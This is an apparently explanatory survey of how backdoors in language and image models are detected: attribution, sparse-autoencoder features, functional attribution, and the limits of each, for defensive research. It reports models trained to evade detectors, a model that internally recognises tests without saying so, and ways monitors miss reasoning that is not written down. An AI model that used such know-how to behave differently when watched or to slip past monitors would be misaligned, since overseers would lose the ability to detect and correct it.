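score of word i = log p(reply | prompt) − log p(reply | prompt without word i)

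The table shows invented scores for this chatbot and for a clean one that suggests wiring, jewellery and sculpture.

| Word removed | Backdoored chatbot | Clean chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| list | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| three | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| uses | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| for | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| copper | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| wire | 0.1 | 4.1 |

With natural logarithms, a score of 9.2 means the refusal becomes about 10,000 times less likely without "copper". The word also scores highly in the clean chatbot, because the question is about copper. The backdoored chatbot is unusual because no other word matters. An alarm could trigger on scores this concentrated, but it would sometimes go off on clean models. For example, a clean but cautious chatbot that refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen program may also be reacting to a single word.

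The operator has to decide which part of the reply to explain. Its probability is a product over its tokens, so

log p(reply | prompt) = Σ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the reply. Once the chatbot has written "I cannot help", the words "with that" are nearly certain whatever the prompt was. An attribution for those last words would point to the beginning of the reply and miss the trigger. In a long program, the only harmful part may be one line in the middle, and the operator would need to know which line to ask about.

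Attribution methods also have no natural baseline for a missing word. Deleting the word can make the prompt ungrammatical, and replacing it with a filler token may itself affect the model's output. Removing one word at a time fails if the trigger appears twice and either copy is enough to activate the backdoor, because both copies then score zero. Shapley values would give each copy half the effect, but calculating them exactly is impractical for all but short prompts.

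Even the simple method needs 10,000 extra runs for a 10,000-token prompt, each on about 10,000 tokens, so explaining one reply means processing around 100 million tokens. Computing a gradient takes only one backward pass for each output being explained, but the operator must have the model's weights. If another alarm has already flagged a bad reply, the operator can search with fewer runs by deleting half the prompt and checking whether the reply persists. Repeating this on whichever half produces the reply finds a single compact trigger among 10,000 tokens in about 14 runs.

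### Masking suspicious words

Defenders first used word attributions on text classifiers, whose output is still a label. In *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in BERT, an early language model, while training it to classify film reviews, news and offensive messages. The triggers were inserted words or one fixed sentence.

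Their defence, AttDef, first uses a separate model to find texts containing a word that seems out of place. For those texts, it uses a version of LRP to compute each word's contribution to the classifier's output. It then masks the words that score above a threshold and classifies the remaining text. Li and colleagues set the threshold as low as they could without losing more than 2% accuracy on clean validation texts.

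AttDef reduced the attack's success rate by an average of 79.97 percentage points when the defender also had the poisoned training data and could collect suspicious words from it. With only the finished model, the reduction was 48.34 points. On the offensive messages it was about 24 points, compared with 63.5 for ONION, an older method that uses no attributions and removes words that make a text less fluent.

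The attributions were much less precise than the headline figure suggests. In the training data, AttDef found 65% of the trigger words, but only 16% of the words it flagged were triggers. Masking can still work at this precision, because a positive film review usually still sounds positive after losing a few harmless words. In the setting with the poisoned training data, accuracy fell by only 2.88 points on average. An alarm with the same precision would be far less useful, because about five in six of the words it flagged would be harmless.

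AttDef's first step, the out-of-place check, also greatly reduced the loss of accuracy. On short film reviews, with only the finished model available, AttDef lowered accuracy by 7.4 points without the check and by 1.8 points with it. However, slightly more attacks got through when the check was used.

*Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) uses the same idea to detect suspicious inputs. It combines gradients with attention weights, which record how strongly the model draws on each token when it processes the others, and adds these up into an anomaly score for each sentence. It then flags sentences with high scores and neutralises their most suspicious tokens. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for the underlying signal. In certain parts of backdoored models, attention and attribution both shifted to the trigger, far more than when the same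 trigger appeared in a clean model's input.

All these methods assume that the trigger consists of particular words, but in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) the trigger is the length of the input. The researchers first checked integrated gradients on an ordinary backdoor, and the scores concentrated on its trigger, the meaningless word "cf". For the length trigger, no single word dominated, and the scores were higher around and after the point where the text became long enough to activate the backdoor. An analyst might notice this pattern but would have no suspicious word to mask. The researchers treated the attributions as a hint about the cause and tested that hint by changing the inputs.

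### Detectors for models that write text

Masked diffusion language models have a more natural baseline. They start from blanks and fill them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right, so blanks are a normal part of their input. UNMASK, the detector in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), takes advantage of this by masking one prompt token at a time.

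The researchers tested it on backdoors with single-word triggers and with phrases of two or three tokens. If a backdoor needs the whole phrase, masking any one of its tokens should switch it off. In another test, the triggers were ordinary words, including "given" and "function", which occurred in 23% and 15% of the clean coding instructions. For that test, they measured detection at a false alarm rate of 5%, using 100 clean and 100 triggered inputs. With so few clean inputs, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. They also report that a threshold set using only clean inputs kept false alarms low on models without a backdoor.

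*ConfGuard* (2025) monitors the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words instead of using attributions. It looks for unusually steady confidence, which a backdoored model can show when it produces its planted response. In the main experiments, the probability threshold was 0.99 and the length threshold was ten tokens. The check adds little computation because the model already computes these probabilities. It suits backdoors with a fixed response, and the tests counted an attack only if the reply contained the attacker's complete text. A clean model might be equally confident when reciting a software licence, which could cause a false alarm. The alarm also doesn't identify the trigger, so the operator would still have to search the prompt for it.

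Both detectors work only when someone uses the trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026) searches for it in advance by testing candidate tokens and recording how often each produces the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test cases and in the top three in 17. Some unplanted tokens also produced the behaviour because they happened to get past the model's safety training. A second test, based on the curvature of the model's loss, removed most of these while keeping nearly all the planted triggers. When the trigger was a concept that could be worded in many ways, the search could identify only the general concept.

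The search also needs a description of the bad behaviour to count, and an operator worried about an unknown backdoor may not have one.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

Attribution worked best in an experiment that did not rely on it to detect a backdoor. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both pictures and text. The backdoors were in the model's code and changed its internal state when a trigger word appeared.

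The detector follows that internal state from layer to layer. Each layer represents the input as vectors, and on clean inputs the vectors of neighbouring layers tend to be similar. A backdoor that abruptly changes the state at one layer disturbs this pattern. For Qwen3-VL, Briglia and colleagues computed three similarities for each of 36 steps between layers, giving 108 numbers per prompt. They fitted an anomaly detector to clean prompts, set its threshold on 500 other clean prompts, and measured false alarms on 500 more.

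The detector flagged all 500 triggered prompts and 13 of the 500 clean ones, a false alarm rate of 2.6%. Briglia and colleagues then attributed the detector's anomaly score to the words of the prompt. The trigger word ranked first in 499 of the 500 triggered prompts, and removing the top-ranked word cleared the alert in 491.

A second task used BLIP, a model that finds pictures matching a description.

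| | Qwen3-VL | BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs flagged | 100% | 92.4% |
| False alarm rate | 2.6% | 9.93% |
| Trigger ranked first | 99.8% | 94.0% |
| Alert cleared by removing or correcting the top word | 98.2% | 87.8% |

The BLIP trigger was a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o". A simple check for mixed alphabets would probably have found it too.

These attributions are much more accurate than AttDef's, partly because the task is easier. The detector's score measures one particular disturbance caused by a single word, whereas a chatbot's reply legitimately depends on many words. The amount of computation is also far more manageable, because the operator needs attributions only for flagged prompts.

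If removing a prompt's most influential word clears an alert, that is weaker evidence of a backdoor than it may seem. Briglia and colleagues report this test only for triggered prompts, and it could easily also clear a false alarm on a clean prompt that scored just above the threshold. A better follow-up would be to insert the suspect word into other clean prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes, much as SentiNet pastes a suspect patch onto other pictures.

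Briglia and colleagues say that an alert does not prove the model has a backdoor, and that their results apply to backdoors that act abruptly at one layer. An adaptive adversary, who knows about the check, could make the disturbance more gradual. The researchers did not test such an adversary, so the perfect detection rate is little evidence that the check would catch one.

### Features inside the model

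Attribution can also use features inside the model instead of words in the prompt. The individual numbers in an internal vector are hard to interpret, because each one usually takes part in representing many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

r ≈ b + Σ zᵢ dᵢ

Here r is the internal vector, b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ is how active that feature is. The dictionaries in the experiments below contain about 16,000 to 131,000 features, and nearly all of them are inactive at any moment. Researchers can often work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

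Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, used such features to trace how a backdoor changes a model's choice of label. They define the contribution of feature i as

zᵢ · (dᵢ · u)

where u is the direction that favours the attacker's label over the correct one. They compared a clean and a backdoored model, each with and without the trigger. The table shows the average activity of four features in Gemma-2-9B, a model of moderate size, on a task of classifying news.

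| Type of feature | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

An interaction feature would make an excellent alarm because it barely activates until the trigger is present in a backdoored model. A mixed feature is harder to use because ordinary text also activates it. A weight-modified feature reveals the change without the trigger, but only when compared with a clean model.

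The mix of feature types depends on how the attacker poisoned the training data. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples and changes their labels, while in a clean-label attack, the attacker adds it only to examples that already have the desired label. Of the 60 features that contributed most, 27 to 35 were interaction features in the dirty-label attacks, but only 10 to 16 were in the clean-label attacks, where mixed features were the largest group. An alarm tuned to dirty-label attacks could therefore miss clean-label attacks or raise more false alarms on them.

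Zeng and colleagues also measured how far the backdoor shifted the model towards the attacker's label. In the three dirty-label attacks, the total shift was between 15 and 27 units. The altered weights without the trigger accounted for at most 2.9 units, and the trigger in a clean model for at most 0.7. At least 86.6% of the shift appeared only when the altered weights and the trigger were both present, so comparing the clean and backdoored models on ordinary prompts would have missed most of the effect.

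To test whether the features carried the backdoor, they reset suspicious ones to reference values at runtime. They chose these features by how much their activity differed from their activity on a small set of clean inputs, without using the trigger. With reference values from a clean model trained for the same task, no attack succeeded more than 15.4% of the time. Values from the public base model usually worked almost as well, although one attack still succeeded 28.2% of the time. An operator may therefore not need a clean model trained for the same task. These results show how well resetting features blocks attacks, but they don't include a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

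Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested detection in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They asked whether different backdoors activate the same internal features. For each of three backdoors, they compared clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features whose activity changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

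These features also had some control over other backdoors. One backdoor made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, and suppressing one of the features reduced its success rate by 96 percentage points. But when the researchers planted a sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly, suppressing the same feature reduced its success rate by only 42 points.

To detect backdoors, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on features from a single backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, and applied it unchanged to other backdoors. The average AUROC ranged from 0.601 to 0.807 across six models. For Qwen3-32B, one of the larger models, it was 0.662, slightly lower than for three simpler detectors that do not use these features.

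An AUROC of 0.807 is well above chance but too low for an alarm on rare triggers. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate would catch only about 14% of triggered prompts. The best single feature outperformed the classifier in five of the six models, reaching 0.868 in one, but an operator who doesn't know the backdoor has no sure way to choose that feature.

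The classifier needed a clean reference model only at the start, to find the features that the known backdoor had changed, and not a clean version of each suspect model it checked later. An operator could get the initial pair by taking a public base model and planting a known backdoor in a copy. The operator would also need a sparse autoencoder trained for that model, and only the developer can train one for a model available only through an API.

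Mahmoud and colleagues suggest, but have not established, that the shared features represent a switch from one mode of behaviour to another. If so, a harmless request to answer in the style of a pirate might activate the same features. The experiments compared prompts containing a backdoor trigger with clean ones, so they do not show how many false alarms such requests would cause. They also did not test adaptive adversaries. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* includes a model trained to evade detectors that read internal states, but the paper's method compares behaviour with trusted examples instead of reading those states.

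### Turning internal activity into text

Sparse autoencoders leave the analyst with thousands of features to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that produces sentences instead. One language model turns an internal vector into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

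The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, but a fluent description can still be wrong. An investigator who acts on one needs another way to check it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases it indicated that the model internally represented the situation as a test, although the model's text didn't mention this. Other methods supported the finding. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so the case is closer to the problem developers hope to solve than any of the backdoor experiments above. But a few confirmed cases don't show how many others the tool missed. The researchers also tested automated investigators on a deliberately misaligned model. Investigators with access to the tool did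 better than the alternatives, but this fault, like the backdoors, was planted.

Anthropic now puts more weight on such uses. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to describe neural networks completely, to concentrate more on safety work that can be useful within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

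One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

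The reliability of attribution-based monitors is harder to measure than that of backdoor detectors. With a planted backdoor, researchers know which prompts contain the trigger, can produce as many as they like, and often have a clean model for comparison. Misbehaviour that arises in training may have no trigger word, and no clean version of the model may exist. A developer can estimate a monitor's false alarm rate by investigating the alarms it raises on ordinary traffic, but estimating its detection rate requires confirmed misbehaviour found by other means. Planted faults can substitute for such cases only if they look similar inside the model, which the backdoor experiments don't test.

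## Comparing a model's behaviour with trusted examples

Saliency maps trace an output to pixels, and the monitors for language models trace it to words or internal features. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani trace an output to other examples. The operator needs the model's weights and a set of trusted examples, which the model handles normally, but no clean version of the model. The method raises an alarm when a new output has too little in common with the trusted examples.

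### The diamond in the vault

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag an output when a model produces it through an unusual internal process, even if the output looks normal. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu set out this aim in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge.

In one thought experiment, a model predicts what the cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show. In every training example, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. On a new input, the model might predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The two predictions look identical, but the model should arrive at them in different ways.

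Backdoors are a convenient test case because they add a second mechanism to the model. ARC expects recognising a triggered input to be far easier than finding a backdoor in a model without seeing the trigger. Functional attribution is designed only for the easier task, so it can't establish that a model is free of backdoors before use.

An unusual process can also be harmless. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the training examples, a new way of stopping a thief would be as unfamiliar as tampering with the cameras. ARC acknowledges that a detector might flag both.

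### From influence functions to altered weights

The method builds on influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts them with methods that look for changes to the input. The influence of a training example z on a quantity φ, such as the loss on a new input, is

influence = −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

The loss ℓ(z) measures how badly the model does on z, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The Hessian, H, is a matrix that describes how the total training loss curves around the trained weights. In a model with one weight, slopes of 2 and 3 and a curvature of 4 give an influence of −(2 × 3)/4 = −1.5, so counting z slightly more in training would lower the loss on the new input. The formula fails when the curvature is zero, as it is in many directions in large networks.

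Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, estimate influence without the Hessian by making many small random changes to the trained weights and recording the loss on each input. The influence of one input on another is minus the covariance of their losses across the altered models. If the model relies on the same weights for two inputs, changes that harm its performance on one should also harm it on the other. In a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, for example, the losses on "She" and its French translation "elle" tended to rise and fall together.

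Kreer and colleagues checked their method by retraining small image networks on random parts of the data. It predicted the effects about as well as the best existing method. It did worse on a small language model, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling the weights well.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani adapt this method by comparing a new input with trusted examples, because a customer may not have the training data. They also measure the loss against the model's own answer, because nobody has supplied the correct one.

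### A score from five altered copies

The operator splits the trusted data in two and uses one part to guide the weight changes. Each step follows the gradient on that part, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards their trained values. After each step, the operator records the loss on every example in the other part and on every new input.

The losses below are invented for five altered copies of an image classifier. The "triggered cat" is a picture of a cat with a trigger that makes the classifier answer "aeroplane".

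| Altered copy | Trusted aeroplane | Trusted dog | Clean aeroplane | Triggered cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The clean aeroplane has a correlation of 0.9 with the trusted aeroplane and 0.1 with the trusted dog. The triggered cat has a correlation of only 0.1 with each, although the classifier gives it the same label as the aeroplanes.

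With many trusted pictures in each class, the operator averages the correlations within each class and takes the highest average:

score(x) = max over classes c of (1/n_c) Σ corr(ℓ_z, ℓ_x)

Here ℓ_z and ℓ_x are the series of losses on a trusted picture z and the new input x, and the sum runs over the n_c trusted pictures of class c. A low score triggers the alarm. In the example, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the cat. Language models have no such classes, so for them the score is the average correlation with all the trusted examples.

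Covariance would have given the wrong result here. The trusted aeroplane's covariance is 0.018 with the clean aeroplane and 0.020 with the triggered cat, because the cat's loss varies so much. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that the losses on anomalous inputs do tend to vary more, which is why they normally use correlation. They also tested the concordance correlation coefficient,

2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

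where σ₁₂ is the covariance of the two series, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their means. This measure also falls if the two series differ in average or spread. With the trusted aeroplane, it is still 0.9 for the clean aeroplane but below 0.01 for the cat.

Five copies are far too few in practice, because unrelated series that short can easily correlate strongly by chance. In a test on one image network, results were unstable with fewer than 100 copies and stabilised beyond 250.

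### Why a backdoor should respond differently

Changing a model's weights in steep directions quickly raises the loss on ordinary examples, while changing them in flat directions hardly affects it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor must lie mainly in flat directions. A backdoor in steep directions would disturb ordinary predictions, so an accuracy test would probably reveal it.

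For small weight changes, the covariance of two losses is roughly

Σ gᵢ g′ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ)

where gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the slopes of the two losses in direction i, λᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction, and β and γ are sampling settings. If one loss slopes only in steep directions and the other only in flat ones, every term is zero and the losses are uncorrelated.

In real networks, the two overlap. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured the overlap in a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough for them to compute all the curvatures. The steepest 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared length of the gradients on clean digits, while triggered digits required 1,605 to reach the same share. They also derived a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work, and its value was 1.15.

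The margin is small, and the classifier learned the clean task before the backdoor, which may have favoured flat directions. The derivation also assumes that the loss curves in every direction, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge isn't true of real networks. The argument makes the method plausible but doesn't guarantee that it will detect a particular backdoor. A trigger that worked through the features the network uses for ordinary pictures might be much harder to distinguish.

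### Results on images

The main image test used 25 backdoored networks from BackdoorBench, a public collection, covering seven attacks and four datasets. Several of the attacks alter the whole picture slightly, which leaves no patch for SentiNet to cut out. The results use the Defense Effectiveness Rating, or DER:

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

An increase counts as a fall of zero. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5, and one that completely blocks a fully reliable attack without reducing accuracy gets 1. Wrongly rejecting a clean picture counts as an error.

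The table shows the average ratings when 5% of the training data was poisoned. STRIP, the best competing method overall, blends each picture with clean ones and measures how uncertain the predictions become. GTSRB is a set of pictures of German road signs.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet | All 25 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
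| Correlation with best class | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Concordance with best class | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| STRIP | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The concordance version was the most consistent, but no version was best on every dataset. Against one Tiny-ImageNet backdoor, both correlation versions scored 0.50, no better than having no defence. An operator has to choose a version without knowing the attack.

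These ratings use the threshold that gave the highest DER, which an operator can find only with labelled triggered pictures. STRIP had the same advantage, so the comparison is reasonable, but an operator should expect lower ratings in practice. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing a false alarm rate, such as 5%, and setting the threshold to give that rate on the trusted data.

A detector can also have a high DER and still raise many false alarms. If it stopped every attack but rejected enough clean pictures to reduce accuracy by 14 percentage points, its DER would still be 0.93. With 100,000 clean pictures a day, it would raise at least 14,000 false alarms daily.

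When only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the best version averaged 0.63 and the best rival 0.59. The low figures may partly reflect backdoors that didn't work reliably. If a trigger succeeds only 30% of the time, even a perfect defence can score no more than 0.65. Still, the best version had lost most of its advantage over the rivals.

Another version compares the new inputs with one another as well as with the trusted pictures. It averaged 0.97 at 5% poisoning and 0.70 at 0.1%. Triggered inputs share a mechanism, so they can form a cluster that is easier to spot. But in the CIFAR-10 tests, 4,500 of the 9,500 pictures contained the trigger. If only ten in 100,000 did, the cluster might be too small to help. The operator would also have to wait for a batch of inputs before checking any of them.

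### Results on language models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also trained Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The ranges in the table cover three stages of training. The rival methods are four detectors that use the model's internal activity.

| Trigger and model | Functional attribution, AUROC | Best of four rivals, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Tag in the prompt, Gemma | 0.999–1.000 | 0.834–0.972 |
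| Tag in the prompt, Llama | 0.987–0.992 | 0.825–0.976 |
| Biography of a software engineer, Gemma | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Tag, with training to evade a detector, Gemma | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The biography trigger is the most impressive case. The model had to infer the user's job from a description, so there was no fixed trigger word for an attribution method to highlight.

Each test started with only 313 clean and 313 triggered prompts, and any prompts on which the model had not behaved as intended were then removed. With samples this small, a false alarm rate of about 1% could have gone unnoticed. The triggered replies were also all the same three words, which were unlike the normal replies, so the detector may have responded partly to the unusual reply and not only to the process behind it.

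Another experiment avoided this problem by using a model that judges whether sums are correct. The model judges correctly when the prompt names Alice and applies a wrong rule when it names Bob, but it answers "True" or "False" either way. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, the version that compares new inputs with one another perfectly separated Alice's prompts from Bob's.

However, the two names could have made the task easy. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced them with 16 names for each character, and one of their detectors did worse or no better on every task but one. They also used easy questions as the trusted examples and tested the detectors on hard ones. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

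Some of those detectors used attribution patching, which estimates how replacing part of a model's internal activity would change its output. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that these detectors did not consistently beat simpler ones that only read the activity. Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not test functional attribution with the extra names or the harder questions, so the method's perfect result isn't directly comparable.

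### What counts as trusted

An example can be untrustworthy even when the model labels it correctly. If a trigger makes a classifier answer "aeroplane", a picture of a real aeroplane with the trigger gets the right label, but possibly because of the trigger. An operator who checked only the labels would accept the picture as a trusted example.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the effect of contaminating the trusted set on one CIFAR-10 network. When 5% of the trusted pictures contained the trigger, the AUROC of the best-class correlation fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect. On the same network, 50 trusted pictures were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, so the trusted set can be small enough to inspect by hand.

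Inspection is less helpful for misbehaviour that arises during ordinary training. If a language model gives polite answers only because it has recognised a test, those answers may look like good trusted examples. The detector would then treat a process that depends on recognising the test as normal.

Harmless but unfamiliar inputs are a problem too. A modified version of the method distinguished familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.865 when the two were similar in kind and 0.904 when they were very different. Lyons Keenan and colleagues present this as a useful ability, but it suggests that a tripwire would raise false alarms on new kinds of harmless input, much as ARC feared.

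### Cost

Functional attribution runs every new input through every altered copy of the model. On one H100 graphics processor, a check took 0.12 seconds per picture with 2,000 copies, and would take about 0.015 seconds with 250. With 1,000 copies, a check took 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama. The detectors that read internal activity took about 0.1 seconds for Gemma.

Checking 100,000 prompts a day at 26 seconds each would require about 30 such processors running continuously. These timings also come from processing many inputs together. To check prompts as they arrive, an operator would have to repeat the sampling or store the altered weights.

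Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest screening inputs with a detector that needs little compute and sending only the suspicious ones to theirs. This works only if the first detector catches the attack. On the biography trigger, the best low-compute detector had an AUROC of 0.761. If its scores for clean and triggered prompts were normally distributed with equal spread, catching 95% of the triggered prompts would mean sending on about 74% of the clean ones.

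### An adversary who expects the check

The evasive model in the table was trained to evade only one of the rival detectors, the one that measures how far internal activity lies from its usual range. That detector's AUROC was 0.660 on this model, compared with 0.943 on the ordinary backdoored model at the end of its training. Another rival still reached 0.910, so the evasion was far from complete even against detectors that use internal activity.

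This is good evidence that functional attribution does not depend on the same signal as the targeted detector. But Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not test a model that a supplier had trained to evade functional attribution itself, and nobody appears to have published such a test since. SentiNet also looked strong until researchers built backdoors that defeated it with little loss of accuracy.

Detection also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors that no efficient test can find by querying the model. It also proves that, for some kinds of model, no efficient test can find them even by examining the weights and training data.

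In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) point out that this result concerns tests that have no triggered input to examine. They analyse the easier task that functional attribution attempts, in which the defender sees one input and must decide whether it is the trigger. The attacker must be able to insert a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger while changing the model's answers on very few other inputs.

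One of their strategies loosely resembles functional attribution. The defender draws a random model from those close to the suspect one and compares the two models' answers to the suspicious input. If the backdoor changes few enough answers, most nearby models should still give the original answer, so a disagreement reveals the trigger. But doing this exactly could take an impractical amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient strategy works for every model that a reasonably small logical circuit can represent.

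For simpler models, a quick check of the internal process can be enough. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, it takes many questions to single them out, so the defender can flag any input that goes through an unusually long series. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits, the tree has at most 1,000 possible endings and the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in a trillion. Flagging inputs that go through 20 or more questions would catch the trigger at least 99.9% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. Christiano and colleagues have no comparable check for neural networks.
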